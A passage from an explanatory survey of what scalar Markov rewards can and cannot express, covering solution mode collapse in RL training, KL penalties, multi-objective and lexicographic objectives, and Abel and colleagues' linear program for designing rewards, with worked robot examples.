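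Training can make a model lose variety, though indifference alone would not. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with ModeBench, a set of problems that have many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a Python program. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses. The paper defines diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

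Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement learning methods on five types of problem, repeating each run with five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to how learning proceeds, since the reward itself does not prefer concentration. A solution that is slightly more common at the start appears more often in the model's attempts, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more common still. Rare solutions stop appearing and then receive no reinforcement at all.

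They also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, these models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but their diversity averaged only 0.23. Among the models with fewer than two billion parameters, the most diverse scored 0.57 but solved only 27% of its problems. On one set of graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95% of the time. These figures do not show what caused the low diversity, because the same models were not measured before reinforcement learning.

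A common addition to the reward is a penalty for drifting from the original model. It equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution q is from the original distribution a:

KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) / a(y)]

Here y runs over the possible answers. If the original distribution gives every answer the same probability, this is the entropy bonus again, up to a constant. The penalty makes the objective curved, so it has a unique optimum. Dymetman shows that the optimum multiplies the original probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. As β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the original model with its incorrect answers filtered out.

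In Dymetman's numerical example, the original model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two incorrect ones with 0.25 each. Filtering out the incorrect answers leaves probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. With β = 0.2, the optimum is already correct 99.3% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in the same proportions. The penalty therefore preserves the original model's spread rather than evening it out or adding solutions that the model almost never gives.

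A real network may be unable to reach this optimum exactly, and a small β can then favour a policy that concentrates on one answer. Dymetman compares two candidates. The first is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered proportions, while the second is correct 98% of the time but gives one particular answer with probability 0.88. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second scores higher because its extra accuracy outweighs its larger penalty.

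d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same trade-off, with diversity falling continuously when there is no penalty.

The direction of the divergence also affects whether the new model keeps the original model's different solutions. The usual penalty averages over the new model's answers, so it rises only a little when the new model drops one of those solutions. Reversing the roles of q and a makes the penalty average over the original model's answers, so dropping a solution raises it a lot. In the experiments of *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual direction led to a single style of solution and the reverse direction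 to several.

d'Aliberti and colleagues' own remedy stores one example of each correct solution that the model finds during training. The model then practises all the stored examples equally often, however rarely it found them. The added term in the objective is an average of the logarithms of their probabilities, divided by their lengths. For examples of equal length, this term is highest when the stored solutions are equally likely, so it does for them what the entropy bonus did for rock, paper and scissors.

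With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the remedy's main version raised the chance that at least one of eight answers would be correct by 90% compared with a standard method, and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. At equal diversity, it was more accurate on average than the drift penalty, although the penalty did better on two types of problem where the original model's answers were already varied. The remedy can preserve only solutions that the model has found at least once.

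## Meeting several standards at once

Alice's rule for rock, paper, scissors set a minimum for each of the three moves, and no single reward could express it. The same problem arises whenever a designer requires a minimum amount of each of several things.

Suppose a robot in an orchard picks one apple or one pear at each step. With γ = 0.9, picking only apples gives a discounted total of 10 apples, and picking only pears gives 10 pears. Alice accepts a policy if its expected discounted totals are at least 3 apples and at least 3 pears.

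If the robot picks an apple with probability p at each step, its expected totals are 10p apples and 10(1 − p) pears. The acceptable values of p therefore run from 0.3 to 0.7. A single reward of a for each apple and b for each pear gives the policy a value of

V = 10 × [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

This value rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as p grows. If any policy reaches a threshold, the policy with p = 0 or the one with p = 1 reaches it too, and Alice rejects both. Two rewards solve the problem, one counting apples and the other counting pears, each with a threshold of 3.

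*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) describes this as the general aim of multi-objective optimisation. It calls a list of numbers achievable if some policy's expected totals are each at least as high as the corresponding number. In the orchard, 5 apples and 5 pears are achievable, but 6 of each are not. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that randomising can produce combinations that no deterministic policy reaches. Here, a robot without memory must randomise to get both kinds of fruit.

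### Four ways to rank policies by several rewards

Skalse and Abate study rules that turn the values of several rewards into one ranking of all policies, including randomising ones. They give four main examples:

- **Worst score:** a policy ranks as high as the lowest of its values.
- **Lexicographic priority:** the first reward decides, the second only breaks ties in the first, and so on, as in alphabetical order.
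- **Number of thresholds met:** each reward has a threshold, and a policy that reaches more of them ranks higher.
- **A floor on one reward:** below the floor, more of the first reward is better. Between policies that reach the floor, the second reward decides.

The orchard shows how the rules differ.

| Probability of picking an apple | Apples | Pears | Lowest total | Thresholds of 3 met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
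| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking policies by their worst score puts the even mix first. Ranking them by the number of thresholds met produces a tie for first among all policies that pick apples 30% to 70% of the time. If Alice wants as many apples as possible but at least 3 pears, the best policy picks apples 70% of the time. All three rankings put some mix of apples and pears above both always picking apples and always picking pears, and no single reward can produce such a ranking.

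Lexicographic priority is the exception in this orchard because a scalar reward can express it. If apples come first, a reward of 1 per apple ranks the policies correctly, since any two policies that yield the same number of apples also yield the same number of pears, so pears are never needed to break a tie.

### Why only a weighted sum works

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 covers every rule that depends only on the values of the rewards R₁, …, Rₖ. If any scalar Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the rule, then so does a reward of the form

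R(s, a) = w₁ × R₁(s, a) + … + wₖ × Rₖ(s, a)

with fixed weights w₁, …, wₖ. A rule that no such weighted sum can reproduce has no equivalent scalar reward at all.

To see why, suppose a third tree in the orchard gives half an apple and half a pear at each step. A robot that always uses this tree has expected totals of 5 and 5, the same as the even mix of the other two. Any rule based only on the totals must rank these two policies equally. A single reward that reproduces the ranking must give them equal values, so the reward for the third tree has to be the average of the other two rewards. The reward for every tree is then a weighted sum, a times its apples plus b times its pears.

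The general proof works the same way. Start from a policy that takes every action with some positive probability. Its visitation frequencies can then change slightly in any direction that the flow equations allow. If a change leaves all k values the same, the rule ranks the old and new policies equally, so the single reward must give them the same value too. By a standard result of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. (Skalse and Abate's version relies on a lemma that the frequencies of all policies form a set without a boundary. A polytope has a boundary, but the proof only needs one starting point inside it.)

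Skalse and Abate compare their Theorem 1 to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining several people's preferences. Harsanyi assumed that the individuals and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each individual's expected utility is the same under both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. In Theorem 1, the separate rewards correspond to the individuals' utilities and the single reward to the group's. Harsanyi's theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, whereas an environment can have infinitely many histories and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

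Both theorems assume that a single utility or reward exists, so neither shows that weighted sums are the right way to combine objectives. A designer who prefers another rule can reject that assumption.

Therefore, none of the four rules has an equivalent scalar reward, except in special cases. The worst-score rule has one if the same reward always has the lowest value, since the others then never matter. The floor rule has one if every policy reaches the floor, if none does, or if both rewards rank policies identically. Lexicographic priority has one if, as in the orchard, there is never a real tie for the lower-priority rewards to break.

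Theorem 1 uses a stricter test than the range criterion, because the reward has to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, including ties. Skalse and Abate chose this test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Even a rule with a single threshold fails this test. "Play rock at least half the time" passes the range criterion, but a reward for playing rock ranks always playing it above playing it 60% of the time, while the rule ranks the two equally. The orchard rule with two thresholds fails both tests.

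### Expected totals and actual totals

A robot could toss a coin once, then pick only apples if it lands heads and only pears if it lands tails. Its expected totals are 5 apples and 5 pears, so it meets both thresholds, but it never brings home both kinds of fruit. If Alice wants both every time, she has to apply her thresholds to each run's totals and maximise the chance of meeting both.

Subramani and colleagues distinguish two ways to specify an objective. One averages each reward and then applies a function to the averages, while the other applies the function to each run and then averages the results. Skalse and Abate's rules are of the first kind.

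This difference also affects whether the robot needs memory. Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition for their result, that a robot with the worst-score objective may have to remember how much of each reward it has collected. That would be true if the objective used the lowest total of each run. When only expected totals matter, memory never helps, because for every policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same frequencies. The even mix gets an expected 5 of each fruit without memory. A robot that strictly alternates, starting with an apple, gets 5.26 apples and 4.74 pears, so its worst score is lower.

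### Two thresholds for exclusive or

Thresholds can also separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in the exclusive-or example, in which Alice wants the robot to vacuum once and mop once each day. Miura gives the robot two rewards. In the household version, both are 0 for each vacuuming. The first is 1 for each mopping, and its value must be at least 2. The second is −1 for each mopping, and its value must be at least −8.

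| Policy (morning–evening) | First value | Second value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacuum–vacuum | 0 | 0 | fails the first threshold |
| vacuum–mop | 4.737 | −4.737 | meets both |
| mop–vacuum | 5.263 | −5.263 | meets both |
| mop–mop | 10 | −10 | fails the second threshold |

The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so a policy meets both thresholds only if its discounted number of moppings is between 2 and 8. On the rectangle of frequencies, the thresholds are two parallel lines that cut off the two unacceptable corners.

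A single reward can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not intersect. Miura proves that with several rewards, the only requirement is that no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. Every consistent set of deterministic policies meets this requirement, because each deterministic policy lies at a corner of the polytope. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies.

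Alice can write these rewards down directly, one for each policy she wants to exclude. Each reward gives −1 for every action the excluded policy would take and 0 for all others, so that policy has a value of −10. Every acceptable policy sometimes acts differently, so its value is higher, and Alice can set that reward's threshold at the lowest of the acceptable values.

Often she needs fewer rewards. The rule against vacuuming a wet floor has four unacceptable policies, but two rewards are enough:

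- The first gives 1 for mopping in the afternoon and −0.9 for mopping in the morning.
- The second gives 1 for mopping in the evening and −0.9 for mopping in the afternoon.

Both thresholds are 0. The factor of 0.9 makes up for the later job's extra step of discounting. In the table, V stands for vacuuming and M for mopping, and the letters are in the order morning, afternoon, evening.

| Policy | First value | Second value | Alice |
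|---|---|---|---|
| VVV | 0 | 0 | accepts |
| VVM | 0 | 2.99 | accepts |
| VMM | 3.32 | 0 | accepts |
| MMM | 0 | 0 | accepts |
| VMV | 3.32 | −2.99 | rejects |
| MVV | −3.32 | 0 | rejects |
| MVM | −3.32 | 2.99 | rejects |
| MMV | 0 | −2.99 | rejects |

Unlike the reward machine for this rule, the two thresholds sort the eight policies without any memory.

### Mixtures that meet every threshold

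The thresholds no longer separate acceptable from unacceptable policies once the robot can randomise. If it tosses a fair coin before every job, it is equally likely to mop at any time of day, so both values are 0 and it meets both thresholds. Yet it vacuums a wet floor on half of all days. The reward machine would give this robot a value of −1.95, compared with 0 for every policy that follows the rule.

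Adding more rewards would not rule out the robot with the coin. It has the same frequencies as a robot that chooses once between never mopping and always mopping. Alice accepts both of those policies, so both meet every threshold she could set. The coin robot's value under each reward is the average of theirs, so it meets every threshold too. In the exclusive-or example, a robot that tosses a coin for each job meets every threshold for the same reason.

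This matters because agents with thresholds often have a reason to randomise. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximises one reward while keeping the values of others above set thresholds. Miura takes the thresholds from this setup but leaves out the maximising. If Alice asks for as many apples as possible with at least 3 pears, the best memoryless policy has to randomise, because picking only apples breaks the constraint and picking only pears yields no apples.

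Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best policy can also depend on where the robot might start. Suppose 30% of the time the robot starts in a different orchard, which has only pear trees. Those starts already contribute 3 pears on average, so the robot should now pick only apples in the mixed orchard, even though that orchard hasn't changed. By contrast, with a single reward and no constraints, some policy is always best from every starting state.

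A designer who knows the environment can find the best policy under constraints by solving a linear program, because the flow equations and the thresholds are all linear in the frequencies. Efficient algorithms exist for such problems. Describing every possible trade-off is harder. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the achievable totals form a polytope whose number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Researchers therefore often ask narrower questions, such as whether any policy meets a given list of thresholds.

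### The dispute over whether a scalar reward is enough

In 2021, researchers disagreed publicly about how much these limits matter. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could explain intelligence and related abilities, such as perception, language and social skills. They define a reward as a single number and argue that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising reward to cover special cases too.

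*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a weighted combination cannot capture every trade-off. Suppose Alice must choose one of three orchards for a season. One yields 10 apples, another 10 pears, and the third 4 of each. With weights w for apples and 1 − w for pears, the third orchard scores 4, but one of the other two always scores at least 5. No weights make the third orchard the best, even though it is the only one that provides at least 3 of each fruit.

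The example depends on Alice needing both fruits every season. If she only cares about averages, she can toss a coin to choose between the first two orchards and expect 5 of each fruit, which is better than 4. When policies can randomise, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, and every best trade-off is optimal under some set of weights. However, other policies may also be optimal under those weights. In the first orchard example, equal weights make both the even mix and picking only apples optimal.

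Vamplew and colleagues also argue that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but methods for single rewards don't all work for longer lists. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly if the designer's priorities change. For example, a robot that has learned how many apples and pears each policy yields can switch policies as soon as Alice wants more pears, while a robot that has only seen one combined score has to learn again from the new score.

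Silver and colleagues define the environment broadly enough to offer a partial answer. Its output, including the reward, can depend on the whole history, so it could reward the robot at the end of a season for bringing home enough of both fruits. This solves the problem of the three orchards, but it cannot express thresholds on expected totals for all policies. If the robot tosses a coin once to choose between two policies, the value of the resulting policy is the average of their values under any reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Yet a coin toss between picking only apples and picking only pears passes Alice's original rule, which both of those policies fail.

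Theorem 1 supports Vamplew and colleagues on what a scalar Markov reward can express, since such a reward can reproduce only weighted combinations. The main hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, which they explicitly distinguish from the reward hypothesis, is that pursuing some suitable reward would produce intelligent abilities. That could be true even if many goals have no scalar reward, so the theorem does not refute it. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal objectives, as evolution has produced animals with separate drives for food and water. But they think it is more practical, and safer, for designers to specify the objectives.

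### Putting safety before everything else

Vamplew and colleagues also give lexicographic priority as an example of a preference that scalar reward cannot express. Suppose Alice has a delivery robot that chooses one route per day. She prefers the route with the lower risk of accidents, and considers the number of parcels only when the risks are equal.

| Route | Chance of an accident | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
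| back street | 0 | 5 |
| park | 0 | 2 |
| main road | 1% | 20 |

She ranks the back street first, the park second and the main road last. A single score that subtracts 2,000 for each accident gives the three routes 5, 2 and 0 points, which matches her ranking. For any finite set of policies, a large enough penalty reproduces the lexicographic ranking.

Policies that randomise make this impossible. If the robot takes the main road one day in ten and the back street otherwise, it delivers 6.5 parcels on average with an accident risk of 0.1%. Alice ranks this below the park because the park has no risk, but it scores 4.5 and the park scores 2. A penalty above 4,500 would correct this case, but if the robot took the main road one day in a hundred, the penalty would have to be above 31,500. As the risk approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

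Shakerinava and colleagues trace the problem to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires that some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Let A be a delivery by the back street, B a delivery through the park and C an accident. The lottery is better than B only if the chance of an accident is zero, and worse otherwise, so no probability makes them equally good.

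In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy the other axioms still maximises expected utility, but the utility may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically, with each number used only to break ties in the ones before it. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events. They also add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular unsafe outcome is worse than any safe alternative. The utility then needs only two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else.

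Lexicographic objectives keep a convenient property that constrained ones lose. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. The reason is easiest to see in two steps. The best policies for the first reward are those that use only certain permitted actions in each state. The agent can therefore delete all other actions and maximise the second reward with the ones that remain, which is an ordinary problem with an ordinary solution. (Their proof assumes that the agent discounts every reward, whereas the probability of ever having an accident is undiscounted.)

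They attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constrained ones violate. In the orchard example, Alice rejects both pure policies but accepts a coin toss between them, which violates the axiom.

Shakerinava and colleagues also compare lexicographic priority with penalties and constraints. For the delivery robot, the methods lead to these choices:

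| Objective | Best policy | Parcels | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract 1,000 per accident | main road | 20 | 1% |
| subtract 2,000 per accident | back street | 5 | 0 |
| keep the risk at or below 0.5% | main road half the time, otherwise back street | 12.5 | 0.5% |
| safety first, then parcels | back street | 5 | 0 |

A limit of zero risk would also select the back street. If every route carried some risk, no policy would meet that limit, but the lexicographic rule would still select the safest route.

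However, the rule allows no trade-offs. If the back street were safer than the main road by only one chance in a billion, the robot would still give up 15 parcels a day to take it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Here, any penalty above 1,500 makes the back street the best choice, but Alice can calculate this figure only if she knows the risks and the number of parcels.

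They also say that lexicographic optimisation "remains challenging", although algorithms for it exist. One practical difficulty is that the second reward matters only when options tie exactly on the first. A robot that estimates risks from experience will rarely find two routes exactly equal. If the back street and the park were equally dangerous, a single unlucky accident in the back street could make the robot switch to the park and deliver 3 fewer parcels a day.

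Some algorithms therefore treat small differences as ties, but the designer then has to decide how small a difference must be to count as a tie. If Alice ignores differences of up to one percentage point, the robot will take the main road.

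## Testing a set of policies, and how often random sets pass

Memory, extra rewards and lexicographic priorities all make an agent harder to design or train, so Alice may want to know first whether one Markov reward is enough. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that, for any finite environment and set of acceptable policies, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities.

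### The linear program

The unknowns are the rewards, one for each action in each state. Alice supplies the acceptable set and the environment, including its transition probabilities. For the equal criterion, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. List the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the visitation frequencies of all acceptable policies and all fringe policies.
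3. Choose one acceptable policy as a reference, and require every other acceptable policy to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a value at least ε below the reference policy's.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return these rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

Once the frequencies are known, each policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the requirements are linear. The margin ε replaces strict inequalities, which linear programs cannot contain. Without the margin, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every requirement.

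The published pseudocode does not bound the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the margin ε, so whenever a suitable reward function exists, ε has no maximum. Alice can fix this by keeping every reward between −1 and 1. The same sets still pass, because she can scale any suitable reward function down to fit.

For the range criterion, she drops the third step and requires every acceptable policy's value to exceed every fringe policy's value by at least ε. To avoid comparing every pair, she can add a threshold t as another unknown. Each acceptable policy must then have a value of at least t + ε, and each fringe policy a value of at most t.

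Rankings work similarly, with one requirement for each comparison Alice makes. If she ranks paths instead of policies, she does not need the transition probabilities, because she can count the discounted visits along each path directly.

### Three runs by hand

Suppose the vacuuming and mopping robot must vacuum in the morning but may do either job in the evening. The acceptable policies are vacuum–vacuum and vacuum–mop, and the fringe consists of the other two. The acceptable policies have equal values only if both evening jobs earn the same reward. Each fringe policy then falls short by

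5.263 × [R(morning, vacuum) − R(morning, mop)]

With rewards between −1 and 1, the best choice is 1 for vacuuming in the morning and −1 for mopping. The margin is 10.53, so the set passes.

For the exclusive-or set, the acceptable policies are vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum, and the fringe again consists of the other two. With vacuum–mop as the reference, the requirements are:

V(mop–vacuum) = V(vacuum–mop)

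V(vacuum–vacuum) + ε ≤ V(vacuum–mop)

V(mop–mop) + ε ≤ V(vacuum–mop)

Adding the two inequalities, and using the equation to rewrite the right side, gives

V(vacuum–vacuum) + V(mop–mop) + 2ε ≤ V(vacuum–mop) + V(mop–vacuum)

The two unacceptable values always have the same sum as the two acceptable ones, so 2ε ≤ 0. The largest possible margin ε is 0, which Alice can reach by making all rewards equal, so the algorithm returns that no reward separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

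The night-time example, in which Alice accepts only charge–return, takes even fewer steps to rule out. Charge–clean is in the fringe and has the same frequencies as charge–return, so both have the same value V. Requiring charge–clean to be worse by ε then gives V + ε ≤ V, which forces ε to be 0 or less.

Whenever the best margin is 0, some weighted sum of the requirements produces a contradiction like these. Most linear programming software can report the weights, so Alice can see which policies conflict. For the rule against vacuuming a wet floor, for example, the weighted requirements can be those that compare never mopping and mopping all day with two policies that break the rule.

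Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the algorithm to detect when the state description might be insufficient for a task. This fits the exclusive-or and wet-floor examples, where adding a record of earlier jobs to the state solves the problem, but not the night-time example, where no record of the past helps.

### Why the fringe is enough

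Suppose a robot chooses between vacuuming and mopping ten times a day, and Alice accepts only the policy of always vacuuming. Of the 1,023 unacceptable policies, only the ten that mop exactly once are in the fringe. The algorithm ignores the other 1,013. Abel and colleagues justify this with the policy improvement theorem.

Suppose a reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every fringe policy. Some policy, which we can call the target, is optimal from every state under this reward. Alice can turn any other policy into the target by copying the target's actions one state at a time, in an order that never lowers the value. If the current policy is not yet optimal from every state, copying the target's action in some state must improve it, since otherwise following the target everywhere would not improve it either. Once the policy is optimal from every state, the target's remaining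 actions are just as good as the current ones, so copying them does not lower the value.

The target must be acceptable. If it were not, Alice could start from an acceptable policy and copy the target's actions until a step took her out of the acceptable set. That step would lead to a fringe policy with a value at least as high as that of the acceptable policy just before it, which the reward rules out.

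If she starts from any unacceptable policy, the copying must at some point enter the acceptable set, because the target is acceptable. The last policy before it does so is in the fringe. This fringe policy is at least as good as the one she started from, and every acceptable policy is better than the fringe policy. So every unacceptable policy, including those the algorithm never examined, has a lower value than every acceptable one.

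The argument requires Alice to classify every policy. If she leaves some unclassified, as Miura allows, these may be neighbours of the acceptable policies. The test then has to include every policy she explicitly rejects, however different it is from the ones she accepts.

### Long lists of policies

Abel and colleagues prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes every acceptable policy. If a robot works 30 times a day, the four-word rule "mop at least once" allows more than a billion policies, and Alice would have to write out all of them to use the algorithm.

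Abel and colleagues also understate the size of the fringe in their appendix proof. They give an upper limit of the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. With four states, three actions and one acceptable policy, that limit is 3, but the policy has eight neighbours, two for each state. The correct limit is also multiplied by the number of states. It is still polynomial, so the theorem holds.

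Under the equal criterion, Alice can often avoid the linear program. Skalse and Abate describe each passing set by listing the actions permitted in each state, which gives a quick test if every policy visits every state. Alice counts the different actions her acceptable policies use in each state and multiplies the counts. The product is the number of policies that can be built from those actions, so the set passes exactly when the product equals the number of acceptable policies. The exclusive-or set fails because it uses two jobs at each of two times, giving a product of 4, but contains only two policies.

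### Rewards with only two levels

The linear program may return any numbers as rewards, such as 0.37 or −0.9. Suppose instead that Alice can only give a reward of 0 or 1, depending on the next state. Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that deciding whether any such reward satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known.

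The proof translates a logic puzzle called monotone 3-SAT into a reward design problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of a group of switches meets every condition on a list. Some conditions require at least one of three particular switches to be on, and the others require at least one of three to be off.

In the corresponding environment, the agent makes a single choice. Each action leads at random to one of several end states, so actions are ranked by the average reward of their end states. Alice's comparisons then encode the puzzle:

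- **Fixed points:** One action leads to an end state called "zero" and another to an end state called "one". Ranking the second action higher forces the rewards of these states to be 0 and 1.
- **Switches:** Each switch has an "on" state and an "off" state, and an action that leads to each half of the time. Ranking this action strictly between the two fixed points forces exactly one of the two states to have a reward of 1.
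- **At least one on:** An action leads to the "on" states of the three switches with equal probability. Ranking it above "zero" forces at least one of them to have a reward of 1.
- **At least one off:** A similar action leads to the three "on" states but must rank below "one", which forces at least one of them to have a reward of 0. (The appendix uses the "off" states here, apparently by mistake, since this would require a switch to be on.)

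A suitable reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If Alice could use any numbers, she could give 0.5 to every "on" and "off" state and satisfy all the comparisons without solving the puzzle.

The difficulty comes from comparisons that Alice can choose freely. If every policy visits every state, an acceptable set that passes the equal criterion needs only two reward values, because Alice can give 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others.

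### Sampling random sets

To find out how common failures are, Abel and colleagues applied their algorithm to random acceptable sets in small environments. By default, an environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. Such an environment has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. For each data point, they drew 200 sets and tested each against both criteria.

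The experiments varied six factors: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly all cases, some sets failed. The share that passed fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike. More sets passed the range criterion than the equal criterion. With 200 draws, the 95% confidence interval for each share is at most about ±7 percentage points.

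Abel and colleagues caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose. For sets of two policies, the default size in their appendix, the share that pass can be calculated exactly. If the two acceptable policies differ in two or more states, no suitable reward exists. If they differ in only one state, listing the permitted actions in each state describes the set, so it passes both criteria as long as every policy visits every state. Each of the 81 policies differs from eight of the other 80 in exactly one state, so under that condition 10% of the possible pairs pass, regardless of the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

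The same calculation for other numbers of states, still with three actions, gives:

| States | Deterministic policies | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 23% |
| 4 | 81 | 10% |
| 5 | 243 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 729 | 1.6% |

When an environment has only one state, every set of acceptable policies passes the test, whatever the set's size. Abel and Ho's informal claim about all finite environments therefore does not hold in this case.

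Larger sets pass less often. With four states and three actions, every set of one policy passes. Among sets of three, only 0.13% pass the equal criterion and 2.4% pass the range criterion. When every policy visits every state, three is the smallest set size at which the two criteria can give different results. No set of five passes the equal criterion, because 5 is not a product of whole numbers from 1 to 3.

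### Sets of similar policies

Abel and colleagues found the fall in the share of sets that pass most striking when the policies in a set were less similar. To control similarity, they started with a random policy. They then made the next acceptable policy by tossing a weighted coin in each state and, if it landed heads, replacing the action there with a random one.

This trend can also be calculated for sets of two policies, assuming each replacement is equally likely to be any of the three actions, including the original one. About 98% of sets pass when the chance of heads is 10%, 59% when it is 50%, and 11% when it is 100%. These figures count sets with two identical policies as passing. The share falls because more heads make the policies more likely to differ in at least two states, and such a pair never passes.

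Abel and colleagues conclude that tasks without a reward are not just "manufactured corner cases". That is right if a task can be any set of policies, but people do not choose tasks by drawing policies at random. With four states and three actions, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible acceptable sets, and only 2,401 of them can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state. If every policy visits every state, all 2,401 pass the equal criterion, so a designer who uses such lists would never encounter a failure. A random draw from all the possible sets would almost never produce one of these 2,401.

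Other natural tasks accept policies that have little in common. In a summary for a general audience, Abel and colleagues give the example of going all the way around a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise. This task fails for the same reason as the patrol on the ring. We therefore cannot infer from the sampling experiment how often designers will run into the problem, because that depends on how many of their tasks are like permitted-action lists and how many are like the trip around the grid.

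### Learning from a designed reward

Abel and colleagues also checked whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm constructs. They used a grid world from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The grid has four columns and three rows, with a wall in one cell, a fire in another and a flag in a third. An episode ends when the agent reaches the fire or the flag. The agent slips with probability 0.35 and moves at right angles to the direction it chose.

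The two acceptable policies are very cautious. In cells next to the fire, both choose a safe direction at right angles to the way forward and rely on a slip to make progress. Each of nine cells offers four directions, so there are 4^9 = 262,144 deterministic policies. Since a reward exists for the two acceptable policies, they must differ in only one cell, so the fringe contains just 50 policies.

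The experiment compared the constructed reward with the usual one, which gives 1 for reaching the flag and −1 for reaching the fire. The agent used Q-learning and chose a random action 20% of the time. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times. After each episode, they measured how closely the policy the agent rated best matched the nearest acceptable policy, counting only the cells that policy would reach.

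With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, its agreement with the two cautious policies levelled off slightly below 100%. The experiment measured only this agreement, so it does not show that the usual reward is worse at getting the agent to the flag. Abel and colleagues note that the two rewards express different objectives.

The faster learning is also unsurprising, since the constructed reward contains a lot of information about the right policy. To compute that reward, the researchers had to know the acceptable policies and the exact slip probabilities in advance. The algorithm maximises the margin between policies, not the speed of learning. A single small grid cannot show how well such rewards would work elsewhere.

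## What the cases share and which assumptions each one breaks

When the linear program finds no reward, Alice can see which of her requirements conflict, but not what is unusual about her preferences. Bowling and colleagues address this with five axioms about how someone compares uncertain outcomes. If preferences satisfy all five, a Markov reward can express them, as long as the discount factor may vary from step to step. A task without such a reward therefore either breaks an axiom or is not a preference of the kind they describe.

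### Four axioms about uncertain outcomes

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as a day when the robot vacuums and then mops. A lottery could be a coin toss between this day and one when the robot only vacuums.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published four of the axioms in the 1940s. For any options A, B and C:

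- **Completeness:** Alice prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery between A and C is at least as good as a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities.
- **Continuity:** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

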